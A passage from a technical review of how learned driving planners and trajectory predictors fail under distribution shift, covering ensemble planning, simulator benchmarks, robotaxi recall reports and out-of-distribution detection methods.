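| Ensemble, worst score | 87.1 ± 14.2 | 87.5 ± 13.2 | 42.0 ± 6.3 |

The four earlier planners succeeded in 0 to 20% of runs on roundabouts. One of them, the deep imitative model, uses maximum likelihood in the strict sense, while the other three learn to copy the expert's output directly. The planner that received exact positions from the simulator failed every roundabout run, so poor vision cannot explain its failures. In the heavy-traffic test, it succeeded in 65% of runs, about as often as the best ensemble.

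### Choosing the path with the best worst score

The last two rows are versions of robust imitative planning, the remedy that Filos and colleagues proposed. They train several models by maximum likelihood, each from a different starting point. Each model $q_k$ predicts the path one position at a time, with a Gaussian whose mean and spread depend on the scene and the positions so far. At each moment, the planner searches for the path

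$$y^*=\arg\max_y\Big[\min_k\log q_k(y\mid x)+\log p(G\mid y)\Big],$$

where the second term favours paths that end near the goal $G$. The first term is the path's lowest score under any of the models.

Suppose a car arrives at its first roundabout and has three candidate paths that end equally close to the goal. Their log-likelihoods could be as follows.

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
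|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the island | −1 | −2 | −9 | −4.0 | −9 |
| Round it the wrong way | −8 | −1 | −7 | −5.3 | −8 |
| Round it the right way | −5 | −4 | −5 | −4.7 | −5 |

Model 1 alone would send the car across the island, and model 2 alone would send it the wrong way round. Averaging the scores also selects the island. The paths' worst scores are −9, −8 and −5, and robust imitative planning chooses the correct path because its worst score, −5, is the highest. But if model 3 had also given the island a score of −2, both methods would have chosen the island. Robust imitative planning avoids a dangerous path only if at least one model gives it a low score, and that may not happen because all the models were trained on data from the same town.

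Worst-score planning had a success rate of 42% on roundabouts and 87% on abnormal turns, compared with 20% and 74% for the deep imitative model. An ensemble that used each path's best score reached only 6% on roundabouts, so having several models is not enough by itself. Averaging the scores worked almost as well as taking the worst one, and better on hills. Averaging log-likelihoods also penalises a path heavily if one model gives it a likelihood near zero.

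Filos and colleagues ran ten trials on each of seven abnormal-turn routes, four hill routes and five roundabout routes. They call the margins in the table standard errors, but the margins match the standard deviation between trials. For example, 42.0 ± 6.3 is exactly the mean and standard deviation of nine trials with two successes in five and one trial with three. The standard errors of the means would be about a third as large, at 2 points for the worst-score method on roundabouts and 3 for the deep imitative model. On abnormal turns they would be about 4.5 and 3.6 points, so the gain of 13 points is less certain. More importantly, the roundabout results come from only five routes. The worst-score method succeeded in 21 of 50 runs, compared with 10 of 50 for the deep imitative model. In a typical trial it therefore completed two routes instead of one, which is weak evidence about roundabouts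 in general.

The ensemble also improved forecasts on nuScenes recordings. Its single-path final error was 7.45 metres in Boston and 8.09 in Singapore, about 9% lower than the deep imitative model's in both cities. These scenes came from the standard test split, so they did not test the ensemble in an unfamiliar place.

Choosing from 64 stored paths made planning 20 times faster than searching for the best path. It worked equally well in familiar scenes but noticeably worse in new ones, presumably because few of the stored paths, all taken from Town01, suited a roundabout.

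### Warnings before a crash and requests for help

Filos and colleagues also use disagreement between the models as a warning. They measure it by the variance of a path's scores,

$$u(y)=\operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big].$$

In the example, the variance is 12.7 for the path across the island and 0.2 for the correct one. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and examined the signal four seconds before the crash, an interval based on studies of drivers' reaction times. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the negative log-likelihood of the single deep imitative model was not. A model can give its chosen path a high probability even in a scene unlike anything in its training data. Because all the collected scenes ended in crashes, they can't be used to measure how often such a signal raises false alarms.

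A variant of the method, AdaRIP, hands control to an expert whenever the variance among the models exceeds a threshold. It stores the expert's path and updates the models while the car is still driving. Like DAgger, it collects examples in situations the policy itself has reached, but only when the variance is high. On the hardest CARNOVEL tasks, success rose with the number of demonstrations. The expert was again CARLA's autopilot, which is always attentive, unlike a human passenger. Filos and colleagues also warn that the method needs many examples and tends to forget what it learned earlier.

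### Current planners at ordinary junctions

Planners have improved greatly since 2020 but still have trouble with turns. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading planners on 269 turns in three photorealistic simulators built from real recordings. When planning from single recorded frames, four of them succeeded at 86 to 95% of turns under a strict rule. When the same four drove the car, they passed only 9 to 68% of the turns, depending on the model and simulator, even under a more lenient rule. Replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100%.

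The comparison covered seven models, including the researchers' own. Five had a "home" simulator, on which their developers had trained them or reported results. On average, these five passed 64% of turns on their home simulators and 36% on the other two. WA-JEPA, for instance, passed 68% on its home simulator and 9% on another. Roads, cameras and software all change between simulators, so, as with cross-dataset tests, these figures don't show how much of the drop is due to unfamiliar roads.

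The study also measured the shift that a planner's own driving causes. At junctions, a planner called garage put the car's position two seconds ahead more than a metre from the human path in 2 to 3% of frames when it started from recorded positions, and in 12% of frames when it drove by itself.

Small errors in heading cause most of the failures. Turning the car by 4° in the less favourable direction at the entrance to a junction made three models fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns that they had otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. Conversely, when the researchers rotated each plan to correct the car's heading error, typically by less than 2°, the models passed 36 of 71 turns that they had previously failed. Rotations of the same size in a random direction fixed three. The correction relied on knowing the human path, so it helps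 to identify the cause of the failures but is not a practical way to prevent them.

DAgger, which trains a model on corrections to its own driving, still helps on unfamiliar roads. The researchers took a lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and trained 5% of its parameters, first on recorded drives and then with DAgger. In the training simulator, the model passed 19% of turns at the start, 51% after the first stage and 76% after the second. In two unfamiliar simulators, the rate rose from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47% over both stages. Leaving out the examples from the model's own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points in each simulator. One of the unfamiliar simulators was only partly so, because 68 of its 100 scenes came from drives that also supplied training scenes.

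Deliberately pushing the car off course and training the model to return was less useful. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a control trained equally long, but on normal turns it did no better in any simulator and 17 percentage points worse in one. Gao and colleagues found that the model had learned to rely too heavily on the navigation route, which is inaccurate at corners in some simulators. A policy trained on artificial mistakes may therefore learn a different skill from the one it needs after its own mistakes.

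### Unfamiliar objects on familiar roads

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) compares pairs of CARLA routes with the same location and traffic. One route in each pair contains a standard situation, and the other contains a change absent from the usual training scenarios, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a road blocked by hay bales. On average, the success rates of seven learned planners were 22.8% lower on the changed routes. The table shows the four best planners.

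| Planner | Standard route | Changed route |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |

A rule-based planner given full information about the scene succeeded on 97.0% and 95.3% of routes. Its developers had extended it to handle the new situations, so its success shows that the changed routes can be completed, but not that they are as difficult as the original ones.

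The four planners still slowed down or stopped fairly reliably for unfamiliar kinds of objects. Their score, which combines driving quality and success, fell by only 7% in those tests, but it fell by 34% when they had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles and by 54% when they needed a new kind of behaviour, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road.

Some planners depended on specific cues. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects, yet its score at a construction site fell from 100 to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. Every obstruction of this type in training had cones, so the cones were a spurious feature in the sense of Liu and colleagues.

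Correcting a planner's own mistakes also improved these results. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) found that near-collisions were far more common when SimLingo drove than in its training data. They let it drive until braking could no longer prevent a predicted collision but another manoeuvre still could, and only then handed control to an expert program. Without this timing rule, the success rate on a standard benchmark was 7.7 percentage points lower, the largest loss from removing any part of the method. Taking over too early keeps the planner out of the dangerous situations it needs to learn from.

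The training had not included the *Fail2Drive* scenarios, yet success on the changed routes rose from 55% to 63%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points over three training runs. On the standard routes it rose only from 79.3% to 80.3%. Zhong and colleagues also gave the planner a newer language model. It performed about as well as the old one in preliminary tests, so most of the gain probably comes from the corrections.

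### New types of road and new cities

Not every planner does worse on unfamiliar roads. Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, trained a planner on simulated streets and roundabouts in Parma, Italy. They then tested it on motorways, at speeds of up to 90 kilometres per hour, and on streets in other parts of the city. It collided in 3.75% of runs on familiar roads and 2.75% on unfamiliar ones. (The second figure cannot come from a single pass through the 100 unfamiliar test runs, so the researchers presumably repeated them.)

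The unfamiliar roads were easier in some respects, because motorways have no sharp turns and fewer close encounters. In videos, the car had more trouble staying centred in its lane at high speed, which did not show up in the collision rate. The planner also received a drawing of the road from above, with its route marked. Motorways and city streets look more alike in such a drawing than in camera images, much as a bend looks like a straight road in Frenet coordinates.

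Rewards can replace demonstrations altogether. *TerraZero* (2026) describes policies that learn by driving among copies of themselves in simulation, with rewards for progress along the road. A policy trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, compared with 0.748 for one whose training included Singapore. The lane directions on the map were apparently enough to keep it on the left. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' imitation policy, which drove on the left in Boston, needed further training with a reward, which made it much better in both Boston and Pittsburgh without local demonstrations.

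### What simulators leave out

A recording of human driving contains only what followed from the driver's actions. A simulator can repeat the same turn with only the car's heading changed, and it can let the car crash. But its software may simulate the consequences incorrectly.

One weakness of these simulators is how they model **other road users**. In HUGSIM, one of the simulators in the *LaWanle* study, most scenarios contain added vehicles, some of which steer towards the car. A replay of the human drive scored 0.88 without these vehicles and 0.15 with them, because a replay cannot react. A low HUGSIM score may reflect strange traffic more than poor driving. Vehicles in the Parma simulator react, but they follow fairly simple rules.

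**Maps and vehicle controls** also affect the results. *TerraZero* reports that even recorded human drivers appear off the road several times as often on its converted maps of Boston and Pittsburgh as on its maps of other places. In another of the *LaWanle* simulators, replacing the program that turns planned paths into steering commands halved the number of turns that one model passed.

Sensor data are the hardest part to reproduce. The Parma simulator has no sensor noise or hidden objects, and CARLA's images come from a game engine. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over to real roads, but they argue that a planner has to be robust in CARLA before it can be robust in reality. This is plausible for failures such as driving into a blocked road, but a planner trained on real camera images might fail in CARLA only because the graphics are unfamiliar.

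## What recalls of deployed vehicles show

The doubts about simulated traffic and artificial sensor data don't apply to crashes on public roads. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Recalling a robotaxi fleet usually means updating its software, and companies have often finished the update before they file. Each company writes its own account of the defect, the crash and the remedy, so the reports are first-hand but not impartial.

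In these vehicles, perception software detects and tracks nearby objects, prediction software forecasts their movements, and planning software chooses the car's path. A crash is evidence about trajectory predictors only if the company attributes it at least partly to a wrong forecast. Companies have done so in at least four filings: Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) and *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), and Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025).

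| Company | What the vehicle met | Date of crash | Vehicles recalled | Software update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Speeding car in a turning lane | 3 June 2022 | 80 | 6 July 2022 |
| Cruise | Articulated bus | 23 March 2023 | 300 | 25 March 2023 |
| Waymo | Towed pickup truck | 11 December 2023 | 444 | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 |
| Zoox | Car leaving a driveway | 8 April 2025 | 270 | 16–17 April 2025 |

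The number of vehicles recalled is the number that ran the affected software. Only five collisions led to the four recalls.

### A bus with its front hidden

In San Francisco, an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out of a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car's software detected both sections at first, but as the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one, and the bus then slowed down. According to Cruise, the software wrongly inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus at about 10 miles per hour (16 km/h), according to The Robot Report.

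The software applied a sound rule, that the rear of a bus follows its front, to a wrong estimate of the front's motion. A predictor that simply extrapolated the motion of the rear section, which was directly in front of the car, might have done better.

This crash was probably not a case of covariate shift. Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, although this particular sequence of movements may have been rare. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, so the software had changed but the traffic probably had not. The company did not say whether that release included a newly trained predictor or only changed how the software handled hidden objects. It also did not describe the remedy, except to say that the problem would not recur after the update. Two days is a short time to collect data and retrain a large network, so the engineers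 may have changed some other part of the program.

### A pickup towed at an angle

In Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight along the center turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. Part of the pickup stuck out into the lane on its right, and a Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit it. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody.

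The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, which kept it angled out of line with the tow truck. Waymo says that in such cases its software may have "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". The company does not give the predicted path. Most towed vehicles follow in line, so the software may have expected the pickup to swing back behind the tow truck and leave the lane clear.

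This recall is the clearest evidence of the four that an unusual object can cause a deployed predictor to fail. Two cars hit the same pickup within minutes, so a momentary sensor fault is unlikely to be the cause. Cars in a fleet share their software, so a scene that causes one to fail is likely to cause the next one to fail too. The two collisions are therefore little more useful than one for estimating how often such failures happen.

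Whether this was covariate shift depends on what the predictor received as input. If the input showed that the pickup was attached to the tow truck, the arrangement was rare, and the training data may have contained few or no examples of it. That would be covariate shift, and more examples of towed vehicles might correct the forecast. If the input described two separate vehicles, the pickup may have looked like one manoeuvring under its own power. That would be conditional shift, and the predictor would need an input that distinguishes towed vehicles from others, as well as more examples.

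Waymo's remedy could have been either of these, or a more cautious planner. The company says only that a new software release contained it.

### Ordinary cars that behaved unexpectedly

The other two crashes involved ordinary passenger cars. In June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, at about 40 miles per hour (64 km/h) where the limit was 25 (40 km/h). The Cruise software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so an emergency feature called the reflexive planner braked hard. But the oncoming car then left the turning lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

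The car's speed was evidence against a right turn, although predicting one from a right-turn lane is normally sensible. With the tyre friction that Bahari and colleagues assumed for their bent roads, a car at 40 miles per hour can't follow a bend with a radius of less than about 47 metres. Most street corners are much tighter, so the driver would have had to brake hard before turning. A predictor that relied mainly on the lane would do well on ordinary traffic but badly on drivers who misuse the lane, much as PlanT 2.0 did when it relied on traffic cones. Cruise does not say what its forecast was based on, so reliance on the lane is only a possible explanation.

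A single outcome also cannot show that a probabilistic forecast was wrong. If 98% of drivers who approach in this way turn right, a model that gives a right turn a probability of 98% is correct, and the planner has to allow for the one driver in 50 who goes straight on. Cruise's account is ambiguous about whether the predictor or the planner was at fault. The company argues that the car took the lesser of two risks, but also says that the updated software, which improved prediction, would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash.

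In Las Vegas, a car edged out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the robotaxi predicted the car would continue, so it slowed down and steered right. The car stopped instead, and the two collided. Zoox calls the forecast "inaccurately confident", which implies that the software should have assigned a higher probability to the car stopping.

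Maximum-likelihood training gives rare scenes little weight, which could explain such overconfidence even if the training and deployment distributions were the same. Suppose that 30% of drivers who edge out in this way stop, but a model gives stopping a probability of 5%. If these scenes make up one training scene in 10,000, correcting the error lowers the average loss by only 0.00003 nats. Zoox has not published the figures needed to check this explanation.

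Zoox found that the problem occurred only when its vehicle travelled faster than 40 miles per hour. The forecasts may have been worse at high speed, or they may have been equally wrong at lower speeds but harmless because the car could stop sooner. With firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 40 miles per hour and 9 metres from 25. While its engineers worked on the software, Zoox resumed driverless service only in areas with speed limits below 40 miles per hour, which reduced the danger whether or not the forecasts were better there.

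### Closed lanes, smoke and flood water

Zoox's May 2025 recall appears to be the latest that a company has attributed to faulty prediction. The 2026 recalls also involved unusual conditions, but the companies attributed them to other parts of the system.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, the software failed to recognise the construction zone (a perception failure), gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards (a planning failure), or both. Waymo does not report a wrong forecast of a neighbouring car, although one could have made that car look like a hazard. The remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them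 higher priority and made the cars slow down when they detected one.

Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but the problem returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight further incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. The new recall covered 4,488 vehicles, which Waymo took off freeways while it worked on a permanent remedy. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again points to perception and planning. A separate recall on the same day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

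The smoke recall concerned 105 Zoox vehicles. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi drove into a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. It then braked hard while trying to steer away. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". The company updated the software on 15 July. The filing does not mention a wrong forecast.

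Flood water caused a different kind of failure, in which the car perceived the hazard but responded wrongly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes a car detecting water that might be too deep to cross, slowing down and driving on. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooded roads.

Smoke, flood water and closed lanes may well have been rare in these systems' training data, so the recalls are consistent with a broader problem of distribution shift in automated driving. But a better training objective for the trajectory predictor would not make a car detect smoke or stop at a flood.

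Waymo's experience also shows that a company's announcement of a remedy is weak evidence that the problem is solved. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining Waymo's software remedy on 6 November 2026, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo said the new software was fully in place. Nearly a year had passed since that statement, so the remedy may still have made such incidents less frequent. For the four prediction recalls, the evidence that the updates worked likewise comes from the companies' own statements.

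### Training methods and failure rates

None of the four filings that cite prediction describes the predictor's training data, architecture or loss. Waymo's researchers have published predictors trained by maximum likelihood, including MotionLM, but the company doesn't say which model its cars were using in Phoenix. The recalls therefore cannot show that maximum likelihood caused any of the crashes, or that an invariance penalty or a worst-case objective would have prevented them. The companies could investigate this by training several predictors on their own recordings from before a crash, changing only the objective, and comparing the forecasts for the seconds leading up to it. One crash would be a very small test, so they would also need many similar scenes that ended safely.

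Failure rates are almost as hard to establish. A recall usually follows a crash or a dangerous manoeuvre, but most wrong forecasts presumably cause no incident because the software corrects them in time or another driver makes room. Waymo calls the way the pickup was being towed "exceptionally rare" but gives no number of miles or encounters. Rivers mentions Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that figure covers crashes from every cause and does not measure how often the predictor was wrong.

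Of the four filings, only Cruise's from 2022 gives the number of maneuvers in which an incident could have occurred. Cruise reports one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. If these incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 4.9 million turns to one in 22,000. Even a precise rate would not show whether unfamiliar scenes caused the incidents, because that would require separate error rates for familiar and unfamiliar scenes, which the filings do not include.

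## Tests of warnings that a scene is unfamiliar

If developers cannot make a predictor accurate everywhere, they can try to detect the scenes where it is likely to fail, so that the car can take precautions. Low confidence in a forecast is an unreliable warning sign, as the Zoox crash suggests, so researchers have built separate detectors. Most tests of these detectors measure whether they can recognise a new city or an altered path, not whether they can recognise a bad forecast.

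### Confident forecasts in unfamiliar scenes

The probability of a scene $x$ together with its future $y$ has two parts:

$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(x)+\log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Maximum-likelihood training fits only the probability of each future given the scene, so the model does not learn how common the scene is. On an empty, straight road in a country absent from the training data, a predictor may be right to put nearly all its probability on driving straight ahead. At a busy junction that occurs thousands of times in the data, it should spread its probability over several turns. An alarm triggered by spread-out forecasts would therefore go off at the familiar junction but not on the unfamiliar road. It would also fail to go off at an unfamiliar roundabout if the model confidently predicted a path across the central island.

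The spread of a good forecast mainly reflects how unpredictable people are. A warning that a scene is unfamiliar must instead be based on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data.

### The Shifts dataset and the AUROC score

The standard test comes from *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021), which includes 600,000 scenes recorded in six locations by the self-driving cars of the Russian company Yandex. Each scene has five seconds of observed motion and five seconds to forecast. The training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. The shifted test scenes come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan, and include rain and snow.

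A detector scores each scene, and researchers usually report its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar scenes that score above a threshold against the share of familiar scenes that do, for every threshold. The area equals the probability that a random unfamiliar scene scores higher than a random familiar one. Suppose four familiar scenes score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and two unfamiliar ones score 4 and 6. The unfamiliar scene scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

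A warning score with a respectable AUROC can still make a poor alarm. Suppose the scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of equal width, and engineers accept false alarms in 5% of familiar scenes. The alarm then catches about 8% of unfamiliar scenes at an AUROC of 57%, 19% at 71%, and 75% at 95%. If one scene in 100 is unfamiliar, fewer than one alarm in 25 is correct at an AUROC of 71%.

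As a baseline, Malinin and colleagues adapted robust imitative planning, the ensemble method of Filos and colleagues. Its AUROC on the test scenes was between 51 and 53%, and an ensemble of five models did no better than a single model. Malinin's group suggests that high uncertainty about the future in all the scenes hides the effect of the shift.

How the baseline combines its models may also matter. It averages the models' confidence scores for their paths, whereas variance among models was the useful signal before simulated crashes. On a weather-forecasting task in the same collection, a measure of disagreement between models reached an AUROC of 80%, compared with 66% for total uncertainty. But total uncertainty was slightly better at identifying wrong forecasts.

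### New cities and bad forecasts

Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, built separate modules for detecting unfamiliar scenes and estimating errors. Their predictor, a version of HiVT trained by maximum likelihood, has an encoder that turns each road user's situation into 128 numbers, $h$. After training the predictor, they froze it and fitted a mixture of six Gaussians to the values of $h$ in the Moscow scenes:

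$$q(h)=\sum_{c=1}^{6}\phi_c\,\mathcal N(h;\mu_c,\Sigma_c),\qquad \text{score}=-\log q(h).$$

The score is high when $h$ falls where the training data have few examples. The module therefore estimates how common a scene is, which the predictor itself does not do. Its AUROC was 56.8%, or 59.3% with a variant of the predictor whose forecasts have a fixed spread. Both figures are higher than those of the earlier methods in the comparison, but still close to the 50% expected from guessing. The AUROC may be low because the encoder keeps only what helps it forecast paths. If a street in Tel Aviv and one in Moscow need the same forecast, the encoder may give them nearly the same numbers.

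The other module is a small network that takes the same 128 numbers and learns to predict the forecast's error. Wiederer and colleagues evaluated it with a retention curve, a measure from the Shifts benchmark. They replaced forecasts with the true paths, starting with the most uncertain forecasts, and tracked the average remaining error. The area under this curve is small if the score ranks the worst forecasts first. On these scenes, the area is 0.536 for a random order and 0.190 for a perfect one.

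| Score | AUROC for shifted scenes | Area under retention curve |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the predictor's own forecast | 50.3% | 0.244 |
| Average confidence in the predicted paths | 54.6% | 0.440 |
| Gaussian-process variance | 52.6% | 0.265 |
| Learned error estimate | 52.3% | 0.232 |
| Density of the encoder's features | 56.8% | 0.440 |

The spread of the predictor's own forecast does not help to recognise a new city, but it identifies bad forecasts almost as well as the learned estimate does. Feature density has the highest AUROC for recognising a new city but is one of the two worst scores for identifying bad forecasts.

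The tasks differ so much because the shift is mild. The predictor's average error, with each path weighted by its probability, was 1.031 metres on familiar scenes and 1.234 metres on shifted ones. Errors vary far more within each group than between the groups. An alarm that separated the two groups perfectly, but could not rank the scenes within them, would have a retention area of about 0.52, hardly better than a random order. Removing all the shifted scenes would lower the average error only from 1.072 to 1.031 metres.

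The learned estimate still worked on the shifted scenes, where its retention area was 0.272, compared with about 0.617 for a random order. This reduction was almost as large as on familiar scenes. A module trained only on Moscow could therefore identify many of the bad forecasts in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. It is unknown whether it would do so after a larger shift, such as a move to Taiwan's scooter traffic. An average error may also obscure rare but dangerous failures, and an alarm about unfamiliar surroundings could be more useful for those than these figures suggest.

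### Forecasting the second half of the observed path

The best published AUROC on Shifts comes from De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*. They start from the idea that an unfamiliar scene would require a larger change to the network than a familiar one. The size of that change is the gradient of the loss, but the loss needs the true future, which a moving car does not yet have. Their method therefore forecasts motion that the car has already observed:

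1. Split the 25 observed positions into the first 12 and the last 13, and stretch both parts to 25 positions by interpolation.
2. Feed the first part into the predictor's frozen encoder.
3. Forecast the second part with a new decoder, trained on the Moscow scenes by maximum likelihood.
4. Compare that forecast with the observed positions to obtain the loss $\mathcal L_{\text{past}}$.
5. Calculate the score

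$$S=\lVert\nabla_{h_L}\mathcal L_{\text{past}}\rVert,$$

where $h_L$ is the input to the decoder's last layer.

The AUROC was 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for feature density. The loss itself gave only 51.0%, so the extra information came from the gradient. A Gaussian forecast of one coordinate shows how the two can differ. If the forecast has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and the true value is $v$, then

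$$\mathcal L=\log\sigma+\frac{(v-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\mu}=\frac{\mu-v}{\sigma^2}.$$

Without its constant term, the loss is −1.8 for a sharp forecast with $\sigma=0.1$ metres that misses by 0.1 metres, and the gradient has size 10. A vague forecast with $\sigma=1$ metre that misses by one metre has a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of size 1. The vague forecast therefore looks stranger when measured by loss, but the sharp one looks stranger when measured by gradient, because the gradient emphasises small errors in confident forecasts.

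This explains how the scores can disagree, but not why gradients should be larger in Tel Aviv than in Moscow. Part of the difference could come from something simple, such as the share of slow vehicles, whose positions are easy to forecast sharply. The AUROC also depends on where the gradient is measured, falling from 71% at the last layer to 60.2% at the encoder's output and 58.7% over all the parameters. If De Vita and colleagues chose the last layer after seeing these results, the 71% is somewhat optimistic.

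De Vita and colleagues also tested the method on the original Argoverse dataset by removing one kind of motion from the training data and treating it as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 71.3% for right turns, 70.3% for left turns and 79.2% for fast driving, compared with 61.0%, 55.2% and 70.8% for the best alternative. But here the unfamiliar paths often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, and the results varied considerably between runs. They suspect that training did not converge because they had removed so many paths. About half the paths counted as fast driving, since the cut-off was the median speed. If small gradients indicate unfamiliar scenes in one setting and large gradients in another, an engineer needs examples of the shift before deciding which gradients should trigger a warning.

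The method did best in a simple highway simulator, where the task was to recognise an episode one second before a collision. Its AUROC was 96.1% at an intersection, where the best alternative reached 67.9%, and 95.8% at a roundabout, where the best alternative reached 91.1%. When cars merged, every method exceeded 99%. The detector had learned only from collision-free driving, and a car about to crash probably moves unusually. These results measure warnings of imminent collisions rather than recognition of new roads. Because half the test episodes ended in a collision, the results also give little idea of how many false alarms would occur in normal driving.

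### Watching prediction errors over time

A weak score can become useful if the software combines it over many scenes. Under the bell-curve assumption, averaging the scores of nine independent scenes raises an AUROC of 71% to about 95%. Successive moments of a drive are far from independent, so in practice the software needs more than nine of them to reach the same AUROC. A slow alarm is of little use for detecting a new city, because satellite positioning already shows where the car is. It could be more useful for detecting gradual changes, such as a deteriorating sensor.

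Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied a classical method for detecting such changes, called CUSUM (cumulative sum). Let $\epsilon_t$ be the prediction error at time $t$, $f$ the distribution of errors in familiar conditions and $g$ the distribution after a change. The program updates

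$$S_t=\max\Big(0,\;S_{t-1}+\log\frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}\Big)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold. If errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of one metre, and their mean rises from one metre to two, each step adds $\epsilon_t-1.5$. Errors of 1.2, 0.8, 2.5, 2.2 and 2.9 metres give sums of 0, 0, 1.0, 1.7 and 3.1. With a threshold of 3, the alarm sounds at the fifth step. One isolated large error usually causes no alarm, but a run of moderately large ones does.

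Even in familiar traffic, prediction errors are larger at busy junctions than on open roads. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) found that the errors of two predictors on three datasets fell into a low group and a high group, with 6 to 42% of errors in the high group. A detector with a single threshold would give false alarms at junctions or react slowly on highways. Their detector estimates at each step which group the error probably belongs to, then uses that group's distribution and threshold.

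Its AUROC was 0.93 for one predictor and 0.95 for the other, compared with 0.87 and 0.89 for ordinary CUSUM. In simulated streams of errors that switched at random between the two groups but tended to stay in one, the average delay fell from 18.7 steps to 11.2. False alarms came about 2,200 steps apart, or every seven and a half minutes at five steps per second.

These figures are not comparable with those from Shifts. Guo and Su created unfamiliar scenes by making small changes to observed paths from a known moment onwards. They chose the changes to increase the prediction error, so a monitor that tracks errors had a good chance of detecting them. The main results also assume that $g$ is known. When $g$ was unknown, the delay rose from 8.2 to 12.4 steps and the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.895.

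Monitors that use prediction errors face a further delay because they must wait for the true positions. The average error of a five-second forecast is known only after five seconds, when a car driving at 10 metres per second has travelled 50 metres. A monitor could check shorter forecasts sooner, but these may still be accurate when the longer ones are not. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) explicitly models the switches between low and high errors and gives guarantees on delay and false alarms, but its monitor also relies on prediction errors alone and so has the same wait.

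### Uncertainty estimates in a new place

Another approach is to make the predictor's own probabilities reflect a lack of data. Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, extended the Gaussian-process version of CoverNet that Schlauch and colleagues had tested in Boston and Singapore. Their method is called SHIFT but has no connection with the Shifts dataset. For each candidate path, the epistemic variance of its score in a new scene is approximately

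$$\Phi^{\mathsf T}\Big(I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^{\mathsf T}\Big)^{-1}\Phi,$$

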